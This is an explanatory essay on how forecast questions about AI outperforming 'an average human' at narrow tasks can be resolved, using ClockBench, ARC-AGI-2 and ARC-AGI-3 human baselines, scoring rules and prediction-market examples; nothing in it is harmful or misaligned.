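# Defining "better than an average human" in forecast questions about narrow AI tasks

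## What a question about beating the average human leaves open

A forecast question is a question about a future event, worded so that someone can later give it a definite answer. Forecasting websites and prediction markets collect probabilities from large numbers of people on such questions and check them against what happened. Many of the questions concern artificial intelligence (AI), and one common type is about when an AI system will do better than an average human at some narrow task, such as reading a clock, solving a puzzle or transcribing a meeting.

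The question "When will an AI be better than an average human at reading an analogue clock?" needed no precise definitions for some time, because AI was so far behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that people score 90.1% on ClockBench, a test built from 180 clock designs, while the best model of March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its high setting, scores 50.6%. With a gap of about forty points, the answer is the same under almost any definition. But the gap has been shrinking, since an earlier article, The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, gave the leading model's score as 13.3%. Once the gap narrows to a few points, the answer depends on how the question's terms are defined.

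### From rough question to ruling

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) call a question like this a proto-question, meaning that its general thrust is clear but its wording is too loose for anyone to settle it objectively. They had AI agents draft 14,073 proto-questions from news articles and company forecasts, then had another agent add precise rules to each. After they discarded duplicates and any questions that failed checks for quality, ambiguity or resolvability, 1,499 remained, about one in nine.

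Resolution criteria turn a proto-question into a usable one by stating which results count as which answer. Metaculus, a large forecasting website, likens them to a legal contract. Its administrators base their rulings on the text of the criteria wherever they can, and they treat a question's background section as context for forecasters that cannot override the criteria. Whoever writes the question also sets a closing date, after which nobody can forecast, and a date by which there should be an answer.

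Forecasters on Metaculus state probabilities directly. For a yes-or-no version of the clock question ("Will an AI do this before 1 January 2028?"), each forecaster gives a single number. For the "when" version, each spreads probability over a range of dates. The site publishes the median forecast, with more weight on recent ones. In a prediction market, people trade shares. A share in Yes pays a fixed sum, say $1, if the answer turns out to be Yes, so someone who puts the chance at 40% has reason to buy at 30 cents and to sell at 50. This trading moves the price somewhere near the traders' collective estimate. Play-money markets such as Manifold work the same way, but with points instead of dollars, and the person who wrote the question usually decides the answer.

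Once the answer is in, anyone can score a stated probability. Bosse and colleagues use the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to Yes on question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer was Yes and 0 if it was No. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Someone who gave the clock question 80% scores 0.04 on it after a Yes and 0.64 after a No. If the criteria are loose enough that either ruling would be defensible, the difference between those two scores doesn't reflect how well the forecaster understood AI.

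The resolver is the person or body that applies a question's criteria and declares the answer. On Metaculus, only administrators can do this, and they can resolve a question as Ambiguous or annul it instead of answering Yes or No. They resolve it as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, such as when reports conflict, and annul it when the facts are clear but the question is too unclear to answer. Forecasters receive no score in either case. Suppose researchers test people and an AI on reading the same clocks, publish all the results, and the AI beats the people's mean score but not their median. The facts would be clear, but criteria that mention only "the average human" don't specify which average to use, so the question could be annulled.

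Bosse and colleagues put the historical share of annulled questions on Metaculus at about 8%, and they estimate about 4% for their own machine-written set. The second figure rests on 100 questions that an expert forecaster resolved by hand. The expert would have annulled three of them for lack of a usable source, which shows that naming a source does not guarantee that a question can be resolved. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources that the criteria allowed for the other two did not publish the required data.

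### Five open points

The bare clock question has no resolution criteria. Anyone writing them would have to specify which people and test items to include, which statistic to use, which AI system to test and under what conditions, and who resolves the question.

"Average human" might mean the average adult in one country, the average of everyone alive (small children included), or the average of whoever answers an advertisement for paid test subjects. The human result with which people compare an AI's score is the human baseline, and even for one published test it can be hard to pin down. Alek Safar, who made ClockBench, calls clock reading "trivial for humans" on its leaderboard page, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, and lists the human baseline there as 90.7%. The Decoder's chart has 89.1%. Stanford HAI gives 90.1%, for correctly formatted clocks. Whatever the reason for the differences,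 an AI that scored 90.0% would beat the average human by one of these figures and lose by the other two. (People who find a task trivial also, it turns out, get about one clock in ten wrong.)

ClockBench is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, that tests models on 180 clocks. For each clock, a model must first decide whether the hands show a possible time. According to The Decoder, 37 of the clocks show an impossible time, and xAI's Grok 4 rejected 63.3% of the clocks as invalid. If the time is possible, the model must report the hours, minutes and seconds, and the date, month and weekday where the dial shows them. In further questions, it must add or subtract time, turn a hand through a given angle, or convert New York time to the time in another city. Most people would call reporting the time "reading a clock", but few would say that of converting it to another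 city's time, which also tests knowledge of time zones.

The look of the clocks also matters. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1, a model that accepts pictures as well as text, extra training on clock images and tested it on different clocks. According to Stanford HAI, training on 5,000 synthetic images improved performance on familiar styles, but the gains did not carry over to real photographs, or to clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. A benchmark of clean synthetic dials and one of street photographs could therefore give opposite answers about the same model. Test makers may also apply a difficulty filter, a rule that keeps or drops items according to how people or AI systems did on them, so the choice of items depends on which people or systems were tested.

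Once the people and clocks are fixed, someone still has to choose how to score the answers. *Lost in Time* (2025), by Saxena and colleagues, scored answers on a set of 62 clocks in more than one way. Exact match counts only fully correct answers, so reading 3:17 as 3:16 scores zero, the same as reading it as 9:40. Hour error and minute error measure how far off each hand's reading was, going around the dial, so reading 55 minutes as 5 counts as ten minutes out, not fifty. The choice of statistic matters for this task. Stanford HAI reports that when people misread a ClockBench clock, their median error is three minutes, while for the models it ranged from about one hour to three. An AI could therefore draw level with people on exact match and still make mistakes that cause someone to miss a train, and the word "better" does not settle whether that AI is as good as a person at reading clocks.

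"An AI" is no more definite. ClockBench's leaderboard, before GPT-5.4 was added, listed GPT-5 Chat at 32.8%, GPT-5 High at 11.1% and GPT-5 Mini at 8.9%, so a question that just named GPT-5 would have covered at least three systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has 18.9% on that leaderboard and 13.3% in The Decoder's earlier report, under the same name. A system's performance also depends partly on its harness, the software around a model that feeds it the task, keeps its notes and passes on its actions. A harness that enlarges the dial before the model sees it, or that takes the most frequent of ten answers, might raise the score a good deal. It is unclear whether a model with such a harness counts as the same AI, and whether the people it is compared with should also be able to enlarge the dial.

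The question may also leave open whether systems trained only to read clocks count, or just general-purpose models. If specialized systems count, the answer may depend mostly on whether any team chooses to build one. A forecaster could predict that from research priorities while knowing very little about what AI systems in general can do.

Writers most easily forget to specify who will resolve the question, because this matters only when something goes wrong. Juan Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes a bet that Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris made in 2016 on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for less than $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sells" and "restaurant" meant (one candidate was a test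 kitchen that gave its cultured meat away), and the two had to bring in an arbiter. The arbiter ruled but, Gil adds, was still not certain that the ruling was correct. Metaculus tries to prepare for such disputes with Resolution Councils. For questions that its staff think especially important, the criteria name in advance a person or group with the authority to decide.

### One set of results, several answers

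An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of statistic alone. Five people, A to E, each try to read the same five clocks, and so does an AI system. Everyone agrees on the participants, the clocks, the AI system and which answers were right. An item's solve rate is the share of people attempting it who solve it.

| Clock | Solved by | Solve rate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | 100% | solves it |
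| 2 | A, B, C, D | 80% | solves it |
| 3 | A, B, C | 60% | fails |
| 4 | A, E | 40% | solves it |
| 5 | D, E | 40% | solves it |

Person A reads four of the five clocks correctly, and B, C, D and E read three each. Together they have 16 correct answers out of 25, so the mean score is 64%. The median score is 60% and the best is 80%.

Now suppose the people who made this small benchmark used a solvability rule, which keeps an item if at least a set number of people solved it, and set the number at two. All five clocks pass. The makers can truthfully write that humans solve 100% of the benchmark, although no one person solved all five clocks. The 100% describes the group's combined results. D and E solved clock 5, A and E solved clock 4, and A, B and C solved the one that D and E both missed.

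The AI reads clocks 1, 2, 4 and 5, which gives it 80%.

| Bar | Human figure | AI's 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 64% | beats it |
| Median person | 60% | beats it |
| Best person | 80% | ties |
| "Humans solve 100%" | 100% | falls short |

A forecaster who predicted Yes could point to the first two rows, and one who predicted No could point to the last. No row captures a further objection, which is that the AI cannot read clock 3, although three people out of five did. Its high total comes from clocks 4 and 5, which most of the people got wrong. If "better than an average human" implies that the AI can do whatever most people can do, this AI does not qualify, and a higher total would not change that unless it could read clock 3.

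The mean and the median give the same answer here only because the AI's score is far from both. One strong performer is enough to make them differ. Without A's extra clock, the mean would also be 60%. On a longer test with the same mean and median, an AI that scored 62% would beat the median person but fall below the mean. In ordinary English, "average" can refer to either.

### Ambiguity and underspecification

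The question as worded has two faults, which need different fixes. One is ambiguity, where a term has several possible meanings, and the fix is to define the term. "Average" could refer to the mean or the median, and "reading a clock" could mean only naming the time or also recognizing when a clock shows an impossible time.

A question is underspecified when its criteria don't cover an outcome that may well happen. Suppose a question about speech recognition resolves Yes if an article in a reputable journal finds that commercially available software transcribes speech with fewer errors than people do. An article then finds that the software beats people on recordings of personnel meetings but does worse than people in most other settings. It is unclear whether this article counts, because the question's writer did not foresee that the software could be better in one setting and worse in others.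 More precise definitions of "transcribe" or "error" would not help. The criteria need a rule for mixed results, such as averaging over named settings or requiring the software to beat people in every one of them.

The clock question is underspecified in many ways. An AI might beat people on wall clocks but lose on wristwatches, or it might read the exact time more often but make much larger errors when it misses. A question can also remain underspecified after a writer removes the ambiguity. "The median score of the people whom ClockBench tested" is a definite bar, but if Safar tests more people, there will be two medians and the wording won't determine which one to use.

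A question can be free of both faults and still disappoint the person who asked it. Gil calls such a question misaligned, and his example is a market contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the contract resolved No because it required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give any. A clock question tied to one leaderboard could also resolve No if the leaderboard's maintainer stopped adding models, even if by then every phone could read a station clock. Gil sees a trade-off between precise wording and wording that tracks what the asker cares about. When a writer cannot achieve both, it may be better to give a trusted arbiter some latitude to rule on the spirit of the question. This latitude causes forecasters little difficulty as long as they can predict how the arbiter will use it.

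That works only if people agree on what the spirit is, and they disagree about what "better than an average human" means. One view sets the bar at a typical person's score, either a mean or a median, like the average result of human testers on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. In the invented example that is 64% or 60%, and the AI has passed it. A second view sets the bar at what people have been shown to solve, as in the claim that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, that benchmark's successor. By this standard the AI is one clock short. A third view compares the AI with a person who is practised at the task, but the table has no figure for such a person. A scored 80%, but may have had practice with clocks or may just have guessed well on clock 4.

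## First view: the bar is the score of a typical person

The plainest reading of "average human" is statistical. To find the average height in a country, someone measures a sample of people and takes the mean or median. On the first view, the same method sets the bar for a task, and any AI that scores above the sample's mean or median is better than an average human.

The best argument for this view is that readers already take the words this way. Someone who reads "70% chance that AI beats the average human at this puzzle by 2028" pictures an ordinary person trying the puzzle. They have no reason to suspect that the bar is the combined result of several hundred people. A question writer who wants a different bar can name it, such as "an experienced solver", so it seems fair to read "average" in its ordinary sense when a writer chooses that word.

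### Mean, median and majority

The ordinary sense still leaves some choice. Suppose $N$ people each attempt the same $M$ items, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if person $i$ solves item $j$ and 0 if not. The mean score is

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}x_{ij}$$

The median person's score is the middle value of the individual scores $s_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j x_{ij}$, where $s_i$ is the share of items that person $i$ solves. A writer might instead mean what most people can do, which is defined item by item. Most people can solve item $j$ if its solve rate, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_{ij}$, is above one half, and an AI meets this majority bar only if it solves every such item.

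The AI in the invented clock example beat the mean and the median but missed this bar because it failed clock 3. Conversely, an AI that read only clocks 1 to 3 would do everything most people can do, but its score of 60% would be below the mean of 64%.

"Better than the average human" therefore points to the mean or the median, while "can do whatever most humans can do" is a separate condition. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 has the most detailed human data for the mean, and two Manifold markets show what happens when a question relies on what most humans can do.

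### How ARC-AGI-2 tested people

ARC-AGI-2 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks and contests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, choosing the size of the answer and filling in every cell. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30, with ten colours, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. In one puzzle, the solver crops the picture to a framed area, rescales the coloured objects and puts each into the hole that matches its shape. People and AI systems both get two tries at each test grid. The puzzles need no language or knowledge of the world, so an ordinary adult can attempt them.

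Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe in the technical report *ARC-AGI-2* how 407 people attempted the benchmark's tasks between November 2024 and May 2025. The participants worked alone at computers in a conference room, at most 34 at a time. They filled in a short survey, completed a tutorial on the interface and then had a 90-minute session. Each received $115 to $150 for taking part, plus $5 for every task completed correctly. ARC Prize's web page for the benchmark, also titled *ARC-AGI-2*, describes them as "members of the general public" and places the study in San Diego.

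The sample suits the first view fairly well. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between performance and any background factor that all participants reported, including occupation, programming skill and experience with puzzles. This makes it more plausible that the sample's average is close to a wider population's, although all the participants had chosen to sign up for a paid puzzle session.

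The participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, or roughly 33 grids per person. (About a third of the puzzles had more than one test grid.) By comparison, each set used to score AI systems has 120 puzzles. The "average human score" on ARC-AGI-2 therefore combines results from many people, who on average saw only a fraction of the candidate puzzles.

### One study, several percentages

People quote at least five different figures from this study as the human score. The highest, 100%, follows from how ARC Prize selected the puzzles: it kept a puzzle only if at least two participants had solved one or more of its test grids within two tries. The corresponding figure for the benchmark's first version, ARC-AGI-1, was 98%, the score of one of the two people who tried the private puzzles. The ARC-AGI-2 launch post (ARC Prize, 2025) lists both figures in a row labelled "at least 2 humans".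 A reader could easily conclude that the new puzzles were slightly easier for people than the old ones, although ARC Prize had made the new ones harder.

The 75% that Chollet and colleagues report for the final benchmark is the share of people attempting a test grid who solved it, averaged over test grids. This is probably too high as a bar for AI scores, for two reasons. A puzzle with two test grids counts as solved only when both answers are right, so people's success rate is higher on grids than on puzzles. The final benchmark also includes a large public training set, where ARC Prize put the puzzles that most people found easy, and nobody scores AI systems on that set.

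In the same paragraph, Chollet and colleagues add that the average test-taker solved 66% of the tasks they attempted. ARC Prize's repository for the tasks, *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, gives this figure for the 120 public evaluation tasks.

The best-known average is 60%. It appears in the launch post of March 2025, as the human average on the semi-private set, the 120 hidden puzzles that ARC Prize uses to score commercial models. It is hard to square with the 66%. ARC Prize sorted the puzzles so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the public and hidden sets, so a gap of six points should not be possible if it counted both the same way. The launch post came out about two months before the last testing session, and later data may account for some of the difference. (There is also a 62%, the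 share of all 13,405 attempts that succeeded, but it includes puzzles that ARC Prize went on to discard.)

The lowest figure, about 53%, comes from an outside reanalysis. It uses a chart in the technical report to calculate that an average of about 4.8 people solved each semi-private puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a summary that accompanied the technical report, gives the number of people who attempted each puzzle as about 9 or 10. Dividing 4.8 by 9 gives 53%, and dividing by 10 gives 48%.

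The divisor of "9 or 10" people is probably too large. It seems to come from dividing 13,405 attempts by the 1,417 puzzles ARC Prize counts in the testing, which gives 9.5. But each attempt was at a single test grid, so a person who tried both grids of one puzzle is counted twice. Dividing by the 1,848 grids instead gives 7.3 people per grid, and 4.8 out of 7.3 is 66%, the same as ARC Prize's figure for the public puzzles.

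Dividing by 7.3 also fits the 75% better than dividing by 9.5. The chart shows about 6.4 solvers for each of some 350 training puzzles. If all 360 evaluation puzzles resemble the semi-private ones, the pooled average is about 5.6 solvers, which is 77% of 7.3 but only 59% of 9.5. This isn't conclusive, because 7.3 is an average over every candidate puzzle, and ARC Prize may have shown the hidden puzzles to more people than the rest. The human data promised in the launch post wouldn't settle the matter either, because the promise covered only public puzzles. Still, 66% looks like the best estimate for the puzzles that matter, and 53% looks too low.

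All these averages also depend on how the sessions worked. Chollet and colleagues counted any view of a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, so a participant who glanced at a puzzle and moved on was counted as failing it. The pay gave participants a reason to skip hard puzzles. Spending ten minutes on one puzzle could earn them $5, while four attempts of the median length, 2.3 minutes, would take about as long and earn about $12 at a 62% success rate. People who had to finish a fixed set of puzzles with no time limit might well have scored higher.

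None of the figures is a median, either. Chollet and colleagues plot each participant's speed and accuracy, but a question that used "the median person's score on ARC-AGI-2" as its bar would have no published number to rely on.

### When AI systems passed each figure

In May 2025 the best models scored about 3% on the semi-private set, so the answer was No whichever human figure was used as the bar. By the end of the year, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 52.9% in its highest setting, and a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54%. A question that closed on 1 January 2026 would have resolved Yes with a bar of 53% and No with any of the other human figures. Without the Gemini system's score, the resolver would have had to decide whether 52.9% beats "about 53%".

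*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that generates many candidate answers and then judges between them. On 3 February 2026, ARC Prize's leaderboard showed a verified score of 72.9% for this system, which passed the 60% and 66% marks at the same time. It cost $38.99 per task, more than twice the $17 that ARC Prize lists for people. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 68.8%, so a question that ruled out elaborate harnesses would have had the same answer soon afterwards.

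It was briefly unclear whether any system had passed 75%. The system that scored 72.9% on the hidden puzzles got 76.1% on the public ones, but its maker measured the public score without outside verification. Later in February, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, clearly above the averages.

| Human figure | What it describes | AI score that passed it |
|---|---|---|
| About 53% | Outside estimate for the semi-private puzzles | 54%, by the end of 2025 |
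| 60% | Average in the launch post | 72.9%, 3 February 2026 |
| 66% | Average test-taker, whole puzzles | 72.9%, 3 February 2026 |
| 75% | Average solve rate of final test grids | 84.6%, February 2026 |
| 100% | At least two people solved each puzzle | None of these scores |

A score of 84.6% on a set of 120 puzzles would leave about 18 unsolved, so a question that set the bar at 100% was still open when AI had passed all the human averages.

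Scores on ARC-AGI-2 were rising so fast that AI passed a bar of 75% only about two months after passing one of 53%. Using 100% instead of any of these averages made a bigger difference, because a system could pass all of them and still be 15 points short of 100%. Misreading which view the question took could therefore cause a larger forecasting error than picking the wrong average. This may not hold for a task on which AI improves slowly, where a gap of 22 points could take years to close.

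Restrictions on the AI systems could matter just as much. The winner of ARC Prize's 2025 contest, where entries had to run offline on limited hardware, scored 24.03% on the private set (ARC Prize, 2025). If a question had allowed only such entries, the best AI score would have been far below all of the human averages when GPT-5.2 was level with the lowest.

ARC-AGI-1 had already shown a similar split. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested people recruited online and found a mean score of 64.2% on the public evaluation puzzles. Yet for 790 of the 800 public puzzles, at least one person found the solution within three attempts. Late in 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the benchmark's semi-private set at its cheaper setting. That score was clearly above the average person's and clearly below the best individual's 98%, so those who said AI had reached human level and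 those who denied it could both cite a real human score.

### Markets on what most humans can solve

A Manifold user called Benx set the bar at what most humans can do instead of the mean human score. Benx's question, *Will there be any text-based task that most humans can solve*, is about whether the top large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) will still fail such a task at the end of 2024. It resolves Yes, meaning that AI falls short, if people know of at least one task that most humans can solve and no LLM can. The question could therefore resolve Yes because of a single puzzle that most people find easy, even if an LLM beat the human mean on every existing benchmark.

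The rules are meant to make the comparison fair. A task has to test reasoning, need only pen and paper, and be simple enough to learn in under 15 minutes. People get an hour of training with an expert. LLMs get the best prompt anyone can write, but they can't run code or use the internet. A task most likely counts if a majority of literate people aged 12 to 70 could probably solve it after their hour of training.

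When another trader asked for something more exact, Benx described a test. Experts would train each member of a statistical sample privately for an hour. Each person would then get five problems, with 15 minutes for each, and win $1,000 for solving at least three. If at least half the sample solved three or more, each expert would win $10,000 and the task would count.

This is a sensible way of locating the typical person. If someone solves each problem with probability $p$, independently of the others, their chance of passing is

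$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

This is 32% when $p$ is 0.4, exactly 50% when $p$ is 0.5 and 68% when $p$ is 0.6. So a task would count, roughly, when a typical person can solve more than half of its problems after an hour's training.

One trader objected that solving three out of five is not what anyone means by being able to do something. His company had tried using a language model to interpret date ranges, and it got at most about 80% right, but the company needed 99%. He was confident that an average person with clear instructions would reach 99%. Benx had already pointed out that a writer can build the required accuracy into the task, for instance by asking for ten easy Sudokus out of ten. But this also changes how many people can do the task, since someone who solves 90% of easy Sudokus will get ten out of ten only about 35% of the time. In a population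 of such people, most would solve one easy Sudoku but fail to solve ten without a mistake, so whether a task is a counterexample can depend on how many puzzles it includes.

Benx then conceded that the test would remain hypothetical: "I don't expect anyone to run any statistical study on this." It would indeed be expensive. With 100 candidates, half of them successful, the prizes alone would cost $50,000 before the experts received anything, and that would settle the status of one task. Benx fell back on describing the spirit of the tasks, giving examples and deferring to what the community could reasonably doubt. (Read literally, the comment says that tasks which most people might well fail "should be considered", presumably the reverse of what Benx meant.)

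The fallback works when the human side of the comparison is obvious. In the comments on a second version of the market, which runs to the end of 2026, a trader reported that ChatGPT had counted two letters "s" in "Blessings". There are three, and we don't need a study to know that most literate people can count them. The fallback works much less well for tasks of middling difficulty. On the earlier market, a trader had offered the product of 78.1 and 63.2, which ChatGPT got wrong, and another replied that most humans probably couldn't do it either. Neither had any data. A third trader was reluctant to bet because the market's creator had a stake in No.

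Traders put the end-2024 market at 95% at one point. The second version, Manifold's *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve*, stood at 66% in July 2025 and 64% on 13 September 2025. Those prices mix two predictions, one about what LLMs will be able to do and one about what Benx will accept as a task that most humans can solve. The price alone doesn't show how much of the doubt comes from each.

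Manifold's *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* is based on a prediction by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and it invites people to submit counterexamples. It also lacked a sample of typical workers, so its creator counted every Manifold user as a typical white-collar worker by default, except people who clearly had some very unusual skill. This makes the question much easier to resolve, but it replaces the typical worker with people who use a prediction market, which few readers would guess from the title.

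### Tasks that untrained people cannot do

A typical person's score is a poor bar when the typical person cannot do the task at all. Suppose that 3% of adults can name every note on a 50-note test of reading sheet music and that everyone else scores zero. The mean is 3% and the median is zero. An AI that named two notes correctly would score 4% and beat both averages, but no musician would say it could read music. An AI might also clear such a low bar by luck. On ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues generally treat AI scores below 5% as noise.

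The objection doesn't apply to ARC-AGI-2 or to reading clocks. ARC-AGI-2 leaves out anything that takes special knowledge, and people who had seen only a short tutorial solved well over half of the puzzles they tried. Most people learn to read clocks as children, and they score about 90% even on ClockBench's odd designs. On tasks like these, the average is a high enough bar that AI systems stayed below it for years.

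Benx's markets avoid the objection by excluding any task that requires extensive training beyond primary school, and the rules give writing a Python function as an example. The hour with an expert then raises the bar a little further for the remaining tasks. This is reasonable for a market about general reasoning, but it doesn't help someone who wants to ask about programming or reading X-rays, because an hour's training would barely improve most people's performance at either.

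A defender of the first view could accept all this and still say that the low bar is correct. If most people can't read music, an AI that reads a little of it is better than the average human. That seems right as a matter of language. But such a question would often resolve Yes on the day it opened, and a forecaster who noticed this would suspect that the writer had a different comparison in mind, probably with a person who can do the task. Writers can check for this problem by giving the task to a few dozen untrained people before they publish the question.

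## Second view: the bar is what people have been shown to solve

On the second view, the human bar is a collection of tasks that ordinary people have solved, rather than anyone's score. An AI meets the bar only if it can solve all of the tasks.

ARC Prize makes the fullest case for this view in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the successor to its ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it wants its benchmarks to measure how AI systems still fall short of that. If a game is new to everyone and requires no language or special knowledge, and members of the public can work out its rules and finish it, then it needs only abilities that ordinary people have. An AI that can't finish the game must lack at least one of those abilities, however well it does on other tasks.

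An average can hide such a gap, as the AI's 80% in the invented clock example hid its failure on clock 3. Someone who wants to know whether people still have abilities that AI lacks will learn more from the tasks an AI fails than from its average score.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use at most a few keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. The player isn't told what the controls do or how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 hidden and uses half of them to score commercial models.

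### How ARC Prize tested people

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 people, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Participants received $115 to $140 for attending and $5 for each game they finished. The staff did not mention ARC Prize or AI.

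Participants got no game-specific instructions. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game, and they had to stop after 30. They could restart the current level but could not return to earlier levels or replay the game. During an earlier preview, ARC Prize had explained that it counted only first runs because it wanted to compare how efficiently people and AI learn, not how well they remember a solution. For the same reason, it did not base its scoring on data from online players, some of whom might have played anonymously before logging in.

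About ten people tried each game. ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them, working independently, finished every level. Otherwise the game went back to its developer for changes.

A rule of two in ten would be weak if people could finish by luck. Suppose an item asks people to guess a number from 1 to 10. If ten people guess at random, the chance that at least two are right is

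$$1 - 0.9^{10} - 10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 26\%$$

About a quarter of such items would pass, and their maker could then claim that humans solve 100% of a test that measures nothing. ARC Prize guards against this by having software play at random. It set a limit of one random win in 10,000 tries at a level, with more allowed on tutorial levels. Hardly anyone could finish a whole game by chance, so two finishers are good evidence that people can work it out.

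*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a later study by a separate group, recruited people online and asked them to think aloud as they played. Its dataset has 144 successful runs by 64 people across the 25 public games, which supports the claim that people can finish these games, at least the public ones. The dataset leaves out unsuccessful runs, so it can't show how often people finish. The runs were long, averaging about 950 actions, though the instructions prioritized detailed commentary over speed.

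### Why 42% and 100% are both correct

ARC Prize published how many people played and how many finished each of the 25 public games. Across all 25, people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%.

One game, lp85, had 54 plays, while no other had more than 15. Without it, the figure is 130 out of 288, or 45%. Averaging the 25 games' solve rates also gives 45%.

| Share of players who finished the game | Number of public games |
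|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| More than half, but not all | 5 |
| Exactly half | 4 |
| Between a quarter and a half | 11 |
| Less than a quarter | 4 |

Every game had at least two finishers, so "humans solve 100%" is true in the sense ARC Prize intends. But a majority of players finished in only six of the 25 games, and a majority failed in fifteen. The hardest was bp35, which two of fourteen players finished. The hidden games are probably harder, since ARC Prize says it made the public ones easier for both people and AI.

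The 58% of plays that failed weren't necessarily beyond the players' ability. Across all the candidate games, the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, far below the 20-minute limit. As in the ARC-AGI-2 study, people earned more by leaving a hard task for an easier one, and some who gave up would presumably have finished if they had kept going.

Other choices push the figure up. *ARC-AGI-3* counts a session as an attempt only if it had more than 30 actions, so it does not count people who gave up almost at once as failing. (In the ARC-AGI-2 study, looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as an attempt.) ARC Prize also excluded the sessions of a small group who rushed through games with little effort. It is hard to tell whether 42% is too high or too low for what a motivated person could do in 20 minutes, but it is clearly the better figure for what the participants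 did.

### How the score works

ARC Prize's headline comparison in March 2026 was that humans could solve 100% of the games while the best AI systems scored below 1%. But the human figure counts whether people finished each game, while an AI's score also depends on how many actions it used. The Decoder warned at the time that people and machines weren't scored on the same scale.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains the calculation, called Relative Human Action Efficiency. An action is any move that the game receives, and reasoning between moves doesn't count. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed it, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts, so the baseline is the third-lowest count whether four or five people completed the level.

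If the baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the AI completes the level in $a_l$, its level score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

A level that the AI doesn't complete scores zero. Matching the baseline scores 100%, taking twice as many actions scores 25%, and taking ten times as many scores 1%. The most that any level can score is 115%. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text also gives 115%.)

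Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For an AI that completes the first $k$ of a game's $n$ levels, the game score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term stops an AI from making up for missing levels by being very fast on the others. If it completes four levels out of five, its game score can't exceed 10/15, or 66.7%. If it also takes twice the baseline number of actions on each of those four, its score is a quarter of that, or 16.7%. The total score is the mean of the game scores.

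François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks and co-founded ARC Prize, defended this formula publicly after the launch. He said that squaring reduces the credit for brute-force attempts, that the weights reward progress beyond the tutorial, and that the approach comes from a standard measure of how directly a robot finds its way to a goal.

Critics replied that the score now combines whether an AI can finish the games with how many actions it takes. An AI that finished every game with 4.5 times the baseline number of actions would score about 5%. So would an AI that matched the baseline on one game in twenty and completed no levels in the others. The first AI would have solved everything by the standard behind "humans solve 100%". ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level, but this makes little difference to the score because the level would by then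 earn at most 4%. The cut-off matters more when counting finished games, since people faced only a time limit.

Anyone writing a forecast question about when AI will "solve" ARC-AGI-3 therefore has to specify whether finishing the games is enough. Chollet's defence is convincing if the aim is to measure how quickly a system learns, which is what ARC Prize wants to know. If the question is whether AI can do what people can do, the share of games finished is the fairer comparison, and the published score doesn't include that figure.

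### The change of April 2026

The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. On 14 April 2026, it became the median, and the cap on a level score rose from 100% to 115%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

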